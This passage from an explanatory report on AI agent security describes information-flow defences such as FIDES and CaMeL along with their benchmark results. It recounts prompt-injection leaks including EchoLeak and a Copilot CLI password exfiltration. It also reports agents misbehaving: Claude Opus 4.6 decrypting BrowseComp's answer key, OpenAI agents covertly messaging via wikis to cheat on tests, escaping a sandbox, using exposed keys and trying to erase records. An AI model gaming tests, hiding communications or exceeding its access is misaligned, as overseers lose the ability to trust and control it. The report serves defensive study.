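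A separate component that never receives web content decides which sites are relevant to the task, so a page cannot cause it to add a site. If a permitted page contains an advertisement from an unlisted site, the browser doesn't show it to the model. Anything the agent reads can go only to the sites on the second list. Opening a page can also leak information, so a fixed check in Chrome allows the model to write only addresses that are already known and public.

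Unlike this full design, the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act as well as read. Parker reports continuous testing with simulated attacks but no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well either version works.

Chrome adds a second model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, which protects it from direct injection but leaves it with less information than the agent. It could flag a payment as unrelated to a request to compare hotels, but it would probably have missed the misleading letter to investors that GPT-5.5 drafted in the tests by Lynch and colleagues, because only the founder's files revealed the fraud.

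### Letting the agent read and limiting what follows

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. It combines Bell and LaPadula's rules on secrecy with Biba's rules on trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a modern version from a team at Microsoft. Each label records who may read the data and whether the data comes from a trusted source.

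When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each part. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. In symbols,

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and the combination is trusted only if x and y both are.

Suppose an HR employee asks the company's assistant to compare salaries with a survey on a public web page. The assistant can now also send messages and edit files, and the company has set two rules. First, the assistant may send information only to people who are allowed to read everything in its context, and opening a live page counts as sending information to the public. Second, it may edit the payroll only if everything in its context is trusted.

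| Latest step | Who may read the result | Trusted? | Open live pages or write to outsiders | Write to HR | Edit the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | Anyone | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads the public page | Anyone | No | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Reads the salary file | HR only | No | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

If the public page contains a line telling the assistant to send the salaries to an outside address, the assistant may try to obey, but the software will block it. The software will also block a harmless attempt to open a second survey. The order of reading also matters. If the assistant had opened the salary file first, its context would have been secret but still trusted, so it could have edited the payroll but not opened the live survey page.

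The employee still gets her comparison, but the rules do not ensure that it is right. Someone could plant a line instructing the assistant to leave out half the survey, and no label would prevent this, because messages to HR are permitted even if they are misleading.

Labels are easy to follow through an ordinary program because an engineer can trace which inputs affect which outputs. A language model computes each word from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell whether a sentence about the canteen menu was influenced by the salary file. FIDES therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything in the context. This is safe but over-cautious, and the restrictions accumulate as the agent reads. Costa and colleagues mention a newer approach that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so the answer can have a less restrictive label.

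FIDES avoids the build-up by keeping restricted text out of the main model's context. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can have the software send "email 1" to a colleague without seeing the text. If somebody wants a summary, a second model reads the email and writes one, and FIDES stores that under another name. The second model has no tools, so an injection can spoil the summary but cannot make the second model send anything.

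This works until the next step depends on the text's content. For example, to create a calendar event if any recent email proposes a meeting, the main model has to learn whether one does. FIDES can limit the second model to "yes" or "no" and let the main model see the answer, although it comes from untrusted email. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and names, and the main model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

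Letting that bit through relaxes a label, and every useful system needs some rule for doing so. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish two kinds of exception. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, as here. Declassification releases restricted data under an agreed rule, as when a company gives department heads a total wage bill. They add that when the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company, the system must limit the answer to "yes" or "no" and also check that whoever gave it had the authority to approve the release.

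Even without exceptions, FIDES gives a weaker guarantee than Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. It stops secret data from flowing directly into a public message, but an observer who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would in effect ban every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

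### How many attacks and how many tasks get through

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Researchers plant instructions in the data and count how often the agent carries them out. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and an attacker who knew the agent's tools. An unprotected agent carried out 152 planted instructions, while FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. These totals leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged, that the rules allowed, or in which the planted instruction changed only the wording of a text, so the zero means that no attack broke the rules.

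The cost shows up in the tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules, with all text in the context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with untrusted text hidden | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered part of the loss in every environment except travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden items. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. On average across the four environments, FIDES led the agent that kept everything in its context by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1.

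A better model can't complete every task, because some tasks require actions the rules forbid. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to choose its next step from what it has just read, compared with 5% in the office tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The system cannot distinguish that file from a prompt injection. The tested version of FIDES also left out the yes/no answers described above, which might have let the agent complete a few of these tasks.

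In CaMeL, a system developed at Google DeepMind, the main model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task before any data arrives. A second model without tools handles the data. What the agent reads can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step to it. The software also tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that would send the value to the wrong person.

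In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents with five different models. They switched off its rules about where data may go, so their results cover hijacking but not leaks. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The benefit varied widely between models. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. The researchers stress that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because the attacks were a fixed set, and people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition found ways past every leading model they tried.

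All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited an agent's trust in instructions from other agents. In one demonstration, a user told a team of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. CaMeL kept this instruction away from the first two planners. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its own instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted these and added the outside email to its program. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass data and instructions to each other separately, no attack succeeded on any model.

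On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo more favourably, as comparable to normal performance, so the loss probably depends heavily on the tasks. A program written in advance fails when the data shows that the job needs another step. It can also continue with the wrong data. When no records existed for the dates a user wanted, a helper agent sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the program used them without detecting the mismatch.

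SPA, the system of Girrens and Wang, also writes its whole plan first, and that alone held successful attacks to 0.4% on AgentDojo. Adding labels brought the rate to zero but reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%. The labels added little security on this test because AgentDojo's planted instructions mostly try to add a step, which a fixed plan already prevents. Labels also protect against a bad value in a correct plan, such as an attacker's account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice.

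SPA's labels also last from one request to the next. An agent might read that invoice on Monday and receive an order on Tuesday to pay it. SPA saves the invoice with its label, shows Tuesday's planner only a description of it, and restores the label when the plan uses the contents. This prevents instructions in the saved invoice from reaching the planner through memory. In tasks spread over several requests, labels reduced the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang concede that the attack was a weak test of memory, since few planted instructions would have resurfaced in a later plan even without labels.

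### When somebody simply asks

Private information can also leak without any injection, because an outsider can persuade an assistant to share it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied assistants that hold one person's private records and deal with other people. In one scenario, an assistant knows about a man's mental health diagnosis, which his former wife wants to discover. She shares a page of true and false statements about him and asks the assistant to clean it up by deleting whatever doesn't match its records. The assistant writes nothing private, but she can tell which statements are true because they remain on the page.

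This trick exposed 75.6% of the private items when the only defence was strict written instructions about checking identities and obtaining consent. A simpler trick, asking the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, exposed 52.2%. The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks every outgoing message or edit in software. It cut the two rates to 2.3% and 0.5%. On harmless requests, FlowSeal was useful 72.4% of the time, close to the 75.9% achieved by the best of five other defences.

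Those harmless requests needed no private information. When the owner was willing to consent and the assistant should have shared the records, FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the items, while four other defences released between 61% and 86%. FlowSeal released fewer mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often. A family doctor's office using such a system would be well protected against snooping relatives, but it might fail to send a patient's notes to the hospital.

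FlowSeal also relies on a language model to judge output, in addition to its labels. Once the assistant has read a private record, this separate model compares any text meant for an unapproved person with the private records and returns "safe" or "blocked". When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that blocked everything, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, 24.9% of the private items leaked in the shared-document attack. The model does well partly because it has access to the private records but not to the attacker's conversation, and an ordinary answer filter may have neither advantage.

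### What each kind of system assumes

Zhou and Zhang group the systems in their survey by what each one controls, and state what must be true for each kind to work.

| Kind of system | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules drawn from the task | What the agent may do for this request | Rules that match what the user meant |
| Identity and delegation | Whom the agent acts for and how much authority it can pass on | Genuine identities and services that enforce the limits |
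| Checks on actions and resources, such as AC4A | Tool calls, files and web requests | Accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and no route around the check |
| Information-flow control, such as FIDES and CaMeL | Where data and anything derived from it may go | Accurate labels and sound exceptions |

A company may need all four, and a restriction can be lost between them even when each does its job. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then gives the agent a credential that lets it send mail to anyone. The mail server checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the summary to Bob. Similarly, if two agents each have permission to buy one item, they can buy two in total when the user wanted only one.

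Permission to read is especially hard to take back. Once a company withdraws an agent's access to a file, the agent can't open it again, but it may already have stored the contents or passed them on. Zhou and Zhang conclude that stored data needs its own controls, and that nothing can recall information that has reached its recipient. A careful operator would therefore restrict the first reading of a very sensitive file instead of relying on revoking access later.

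### Whether the limits survive ordinary use

People who set an agent's permissions are tempted to grant too many, because an agent with more access gets more done. Christodorescu and colleagues trace several of their 11 real attacks partly to agents with more access than they needed. AC4A lets people set narrow permissions but doesn't require them to. Zhou and Zhang would start earlier, with the choice of plan. An agent that has to write a report might process approved records on the company's own computers, or it might send a larger set to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs every permission it requests, so a check of its permissions would find nothing excessive. One has to compare the plans to see that the first needs less. The survey's proposal, which is sensible but untested, is to let an agent explore with limited access, look for an adequate plan within it, and ask for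 more only if there is none.

A similar problem affects systems that ask people for approval. Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and is designed to ask before it buys something or sends a message. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause fatigue, and a tired user who clicks "allow" each time provides no protection. Labels can help identify which actions need a person's approval. Prudentia, a system built on FIDES and described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), asks for approval only when an action fails a check, and gives the planner the rules so that it can look for actions that pass. It needed less human help than FIDES and completed about as many tasks or more. Fewer requests give people a better chance of reading each one, but the number of requests doesn't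 measure whether people read them.

The most serious practical objection is that useful work often requires wide reading. Information-flow control partly answers this by letting an agent read widely and blocking certain actions instead. The results for FIDES and CaMeL both suggest that better models also lose less usefulness under these restrictions. Some loss remains because people sometimes want an agent to act on a document that somebody else wrote. A company can authorise predictable cases in advance, such as by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. Girrens and Wang suggest finer labels, so that the agent could trust an invoice's date without trusting its account number. Each of these exceptions restores some usefulness but also gives an attacker a target, though a smaller one.

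### Dangerous subjects on public pages

These rules can prevent many leaks and hijackings, but they do very little to stop a user who wants dangerous help. Suppose a user asks an assistant to gather and explain published papers on a dangerous virus. The papers are labelled public, so anyone may read the result. They are also labelled untrusted, which stops the assistant from taking actions such as editing the payroll but not from answering the question. FIDES, as tested, treats a reply to the user as harmless and doesn't check it. Chrome's lists would not help either, because they allow sites relevant to the task, including those with the papers.

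A system could instead grant permission by subject or by user. The rules for combining labels would stay the same. If the software marked a paper as suitable only for approved virologists, anything the assistant derived from the paper would inherit the mark, as with the salary file, and the assistant could not pass it to users without that approval.

Ordinary software can mark a salary file by checking its owner and known location, but a classifier has to recognise a hazardous page by its content, because the page may be anywhere on the web. Tests by Nawal and colleagues suggest that a permission based on Llama Guard would miss most such pages. Cautious labelling would also cause problems, since one marked paper among forty would block a student's whole literature review.

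Such labels also do not solve the aggregation problem, because a result that combines two public pages is always labeled public, however dangerous the combination is.

Deciding access user by user avoids some of this difficulty when the material is in a closed collection, such as the databases for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The operator knows what is in the collection, so it only has to check who is asking. On the open web, the operator would have to identify both who is asking and what the subject is.

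The tests of FIDES, CaMeL, SPA and FlowSeal all concern the source, trustworthiness or ownership of data, so their low attack rates don't show whether restricting access by subject would work. In the closest experiment described earlier, Roland and colleagues could switch a model's knowledge of virology on for one group of users and off for another, but they did not restrict which pages the model could open. A fair test of page permissions would have to let users paste in their own text, and measure how often unapproved users still got explanations of hazardous material and how often the system refused ordinary biology questions.

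## What has been observed when models read the live web and private files

Tests such as AgentDojo use simulated mailboxes, so an agent can find only what the researchers put there. On the live web and in real company files, agents have found things nobody meant them to find, including the answers to a test one agent was taking.

### A test whose answers were online

BrowseComp is OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. It tests how well a model can search, so the model needs wide access to the web, but its final output can be a few words. OpenAI published the answers in encrypted form. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on two of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers.

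According to The Decoder, the model went through a list of known tests and ruled out one, GAIA, after checking 122 of its questions. It then had sub-agents, which work under its direction, search for BrowseComp and a way to decrypt it. The public source code contained the encryption method and the key, so the model wrote a program to read the answers. Its web tool couldn't handle the encrypted file's format, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

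flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the model cracked nothing, because the key was publicly available. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it makes the case more relevant here, because the model got the answers by reading public pages and running a short program, after about 30 million tokens of ordinary research had failed.

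A filter on the final answer would not have caught the problem, because the answer was correct. Anthropic had to examine how the model reached it, and its first method missed some cases. The revised system card for Opus 4.6 reports that a better method flagged three more answers that the model, working as a single agent, had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

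When Opus 4.6 worked as a team of agents, the method flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added to its list of blocked pages and reran those problems without the leaked answers, and the model still got 8 right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, also had 11 flagged answers as a team, but got only 5 right when Anthropic reran them the same way.

These reruns are useful because they compare the same model on the same problems with more and less reading access. The leaked answers seem to have made less difference to the stronger model, although 11 problems are too few to be sure. Blocking pages works only for leaks the developer has already found.

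### Searches that leave something behind

Anthropic also found that agents' search queries had become permanent pages on shopping sites. A later agent working on the same problem could find such a page and read an earlier agent's query, without either intending to communicate. Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. A developer who clears an agent's context after every run can still break this rule, because the agent's queries may remain on the web where the next agent can read them.

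Agents have also left messages on websites deliberately. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that agents from OpenAI had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for cheating on tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that the researchers then found close to 30 edits by agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. The agents had left links there to help each other with tasks. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

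The wiki agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from anything to leave messages. The researchers distinguish them from another group of OpenAI agents, which escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

The same investigation found a real example of a page request acting as an output. Agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. These requests put queries about FBI crime data and one person's access key into a log that the university publishes.

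Agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to fetch data from the FBI's crime-statistics site. In this case, reading gave the agents a means of acting as well as information. The researchers add that the figures were public and that the agents only got around limits on automated access, without entering a private database.

Later counts were larger. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, traced OpenAI agents to 55 sites between March and September 2026, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the data was public, but the company also found attempts to create accounts and locate exposed configuration files, and evidence that agents had tried to erase records.

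OpenAI gave a milder account, reporting that its models had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and public census data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to the agency's systems. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agents read this data during testing and also targeted Department of Education sites. The accounts cover different sites, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

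### Leaks that began with something an assistant read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is similar to the summary assistant in this report's running example. It answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files, chats and internal documents. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal any data in Copilot's context by sending one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

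Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that the attack got past several defences in turn, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect prompt injections and a check on links in Copilot's answers. So Microsoft was checking both what Copilot read and what it wrote, and neither check was reliable enough. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which had a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News reported in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) that there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

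Copilot also had rules about who may see which files. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that the attack got around them by influencing how Copilot interpreted a request from a user who was allowed to see the data. The researchers argued that an email from a stranger should not be able to affect how privileged files are handled at all. Biba's rules and the trust labels in FIDES are meant to prevent this kind of influence.

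The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the conditions for such a leak the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Together, these conditions let an attacker write text that instructs the model to collect the data and send it out. This kind of leak cannot happen if any one of them is missing.

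A designer can therefore keep the assistant away from private files, keep it away from text written by outsiders, or close every route by which it could send data out. The summary assistant has no such route if it reads only saved pages and its summary goes only to an employee who may see the data. If it also opens live pages, it meets all three conditions. The trifecta is a useful check for the risk of data theft, but it doesn't cover every harm. The BrowseComp case involved no private data, and the emails in Anthropic's blackmail tests gave the model an opportunity for blackmail without instructing it to do anything.

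Companies have often chosen to block the ways data can leave, because this keeps the product useful. When a researcher showed in 2024 that GitHub's Copilot Chat could leak private code, GitHub restricted which outside sites the chat could load content from. Copilot Chat could still read the code and any untrusted text next to it. Willison (2024) lists five earlier products with the same kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q.

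In 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found another way to get data out of Copilot Chat. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz obtained access keys for cloud services and details of undisclosed software flaws. The attack bypassed a browser restriction on outside content, which shows how hard it is to be sure that every way of sending data out is blocked.

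GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows, which let an agent work on an organisation's public and private code, had a related problem in 2026. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider without an account at the organisation could obtain private code by posting untrusted text in one of its public projects. An agent restricted to the public project would have had no private code to leak.

### GitHub Copilot CLI and the user's responsibility

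Copilot CLI is GitHub's programming agent for the command line. It runs with the developer's access, so it can open any file the developer can. In autopilot mode, it carries out one step after another without asking for approval.

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a test in which a researcher asked an AI coding agent, in autopilot mode, to read one web page. Hidden instructions on the page got past the safety filters. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, reports that a file of production passwords and keys reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and that the developer saw nothing on the screen to indicate that a file had left the machine.

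The result depended on the model. One carried out the instructions in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot's automatic setting chooses the model without telling the user which one, so a developer who relies on the model to refuse might not know which model they are relying on.

GitHub does not consider the reported issue a vulnerability, as 三村 (2026) also notes in a Japanese account, *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証*. According to Heaton, GitHub told The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

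GitHub's position has some merit, because autopilot is optional and a developer who leaves approval prompts on has a chance to stop a suspicious step. But GitHub asks users to restrict what the agent reads, and they can't do this well by looking at a page, because the harmful text may be invisible to them. Almost any web page is untrusted in this sense, so following GitHub's advice would rule out autopilot for much of the reading that makes the agent useful.

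A month earlier, GitHub had announced a more practical read restriction in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). Copilot CLI would respect administrators' lists of files to keep out of the model's context. If such a list works as described and includes the password file, the agent has no passwords in its context to leak. GitHub offers the feature to business customers, so it doesn't help a developer working alone. Heaton's simpler advice, which doesn't depend on the agent, is to keep production passwords off developers' machines.

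### How common such cases are

We can't calculate a rate of harm from the reported cases, because companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents completed without trouble. BrowseComp is a partial exception, with two decryptions in 1,266 problems, or about one in 630. But its questions are extremely hard, and a model is probably more likely to try a workaround when it can't find the answer honestly. Adversa's 50% is how often a prepared attack works on one model, not how likely a developer is to open a page containing that attack.

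Many cases probably go unreported. Outside researchers were able to find the messages on wikis and text-sharing sites only because those sites were public. If agents left similar messages on a company's internal servers, only the company could find them. Data theft is even easier to miss because, as Lampson observed half a century ago, a leak usually leaves its victim no sign. The lack of evidence that criminals used EchoLeak is therefore only mildly reassuring.

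Other pressures make incidents look more common or more serious. Security companies found many of the leaks described above, and a dramatic discovery is good advertising for them. Public databases also group very different events together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that lists the BrowseComp case as *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary. A simple count of entries would give a model cheating on a test the same weight as a theft of medical records.

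It's also hard to know what would have happened if the systems had read less, because only Anthropic's reruns, among these cases, include a comparison with the same system under narrower read access. Copilot could not have leaked a file it couldn't open, so a read restriction would certainly have worked in that narrow sense. But nobody measured how much useful work the restriction would have prevented, or whether employees would have pasted the same files into the chat themselves.

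### Letting an agent read without letting it act

Some organisations are restricting AI agents without waiting for better figures. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, announced that it would not let outside AI agents act in its customers' accounts. According to a CNBC report cited in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026), agents may still read some data, such as a balance, through a connecting service like Plaid, but they may not send money or pay bills. The bank gave no date for allowing more.

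An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can, so the bank cannot let it read the balance without also letting it make payments. A connecting service can provide only the balance. In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), a JPMorgan spokesperson says the bank blocks agents that use customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers have authorised. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes a ban on moving money and paying bills.

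Other financial companies have made different choices. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes those of Schwab, Citi and Bank of America, and Hong describes those of the German bank Scalable Capital.

| Company | What an outside agent may read | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Some data, such as balances, through a connecting service | No payments or transfers |
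| Charles Schwab (planned) | Balances and investment research, through a controlled channel | No transfers |
| Scalable Capital | Customers' portfolios | Set up savings plans and place trades that the user approves, but make no payments or withdrawals |
| Citigroup | Nothing by logging in to an account | No transactions on its digital platform |
| Bank of America | Restricted access to accounts | Its chief executive wants a person involved before money leaves |

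These rules protect the customer's money better than the customer's privacy. Once the bank shares a balance with an outside agent, it no longer controls that information. If the agent also reads web pages and can send messages, it meets the conditions of the lethal trifecta even though it can't move money. An attacker could learn the customer's balance and use it to plan a fraud. To prevent this, whoever runs the agent would have to restrict what else it reads or where it can send data.

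The banks' caution is also weak evidence about how dangerous the agents are. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Axios reported that some appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*. Banks also have business reasons to keep agents out. JPMorgan is testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned that agents could shift deposits from current accounts paying about 0.1% to accounts paying 3.3% or more, depriving banks of cheap funding. The head of Wells Fargo called this worry completely overblown.

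Some smaller US banks disagree with the restrictions and are giving agents access to accounts, Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. If those banks publish their losses, they could provide the missing comparison. It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argues that customers who authorise an outside agent must take responsibility for that decision, but 财联社 notes that no US federal law fully settles how the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user share responsibility.

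ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode instead separates reading from sending by using saved pages. In the trifecta, it keeps the private data and the untrusted text but closes one important route for sending data out. A mode like this would have prevented the requests that wrote an access key into Vanderbilt's public log. Claude might still have found the BrowseComp answers, because the source code and the encrypted file could have been among the saved pages. A user who needs live pages can leave the mode off and accept the risk.

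Companies face a similar choice with the agents they run themselves. Brown quotes the Microsoft executive Nadim Abdo, who would apply least privilege to these agents and withdraw each permission once the task is done. Abdo would also give each agent its own identity, so that its permissions and actions are separate from those of the employee who uses it. Tailscale, a company whose software links computers into private networks, gives the same advice for OpenAI's cloud programming agent. It warns that the agent could, by default, reach nearly everything on such a network.

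Brown points out that an agent permitted only to approve expenses can still be tricked into approving a false claim, but it has no access to the payroll. Narrow permissions therefore limit the loss without requiring anyone to predict which email will cause it.

### When the model produces the dangerous knowledge

Restricting what a model reads does not help if the model works out the dangerous knowledge itself. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks.

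Filtering the training data could not have removed these findings, because nobody had written them down. The companies might have had to withhold a lot of ordinary mathematics from the models to prevent the discoveries, which would also have made the models useless for repairing the weaknesses. The remaining options are to limit who sees the results and what the models will help with.

By not publishing the findings, the companies have also, for now, kept other developers' models from learning them in training or finding them through a web search. Another capable model could still make the same discovery on its own.

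Building a filter requires some knowledge of what it should block, a problem that Bogen and colleagues described and that also applies to the new safeguards. The companies could train a classifier on the secret findings, but this would store them in one more place. Or they could block a broader range of work on breaking codes, including work by cryptographers who test systems to fix them. While the findings stay secret, outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards stop the right requests.
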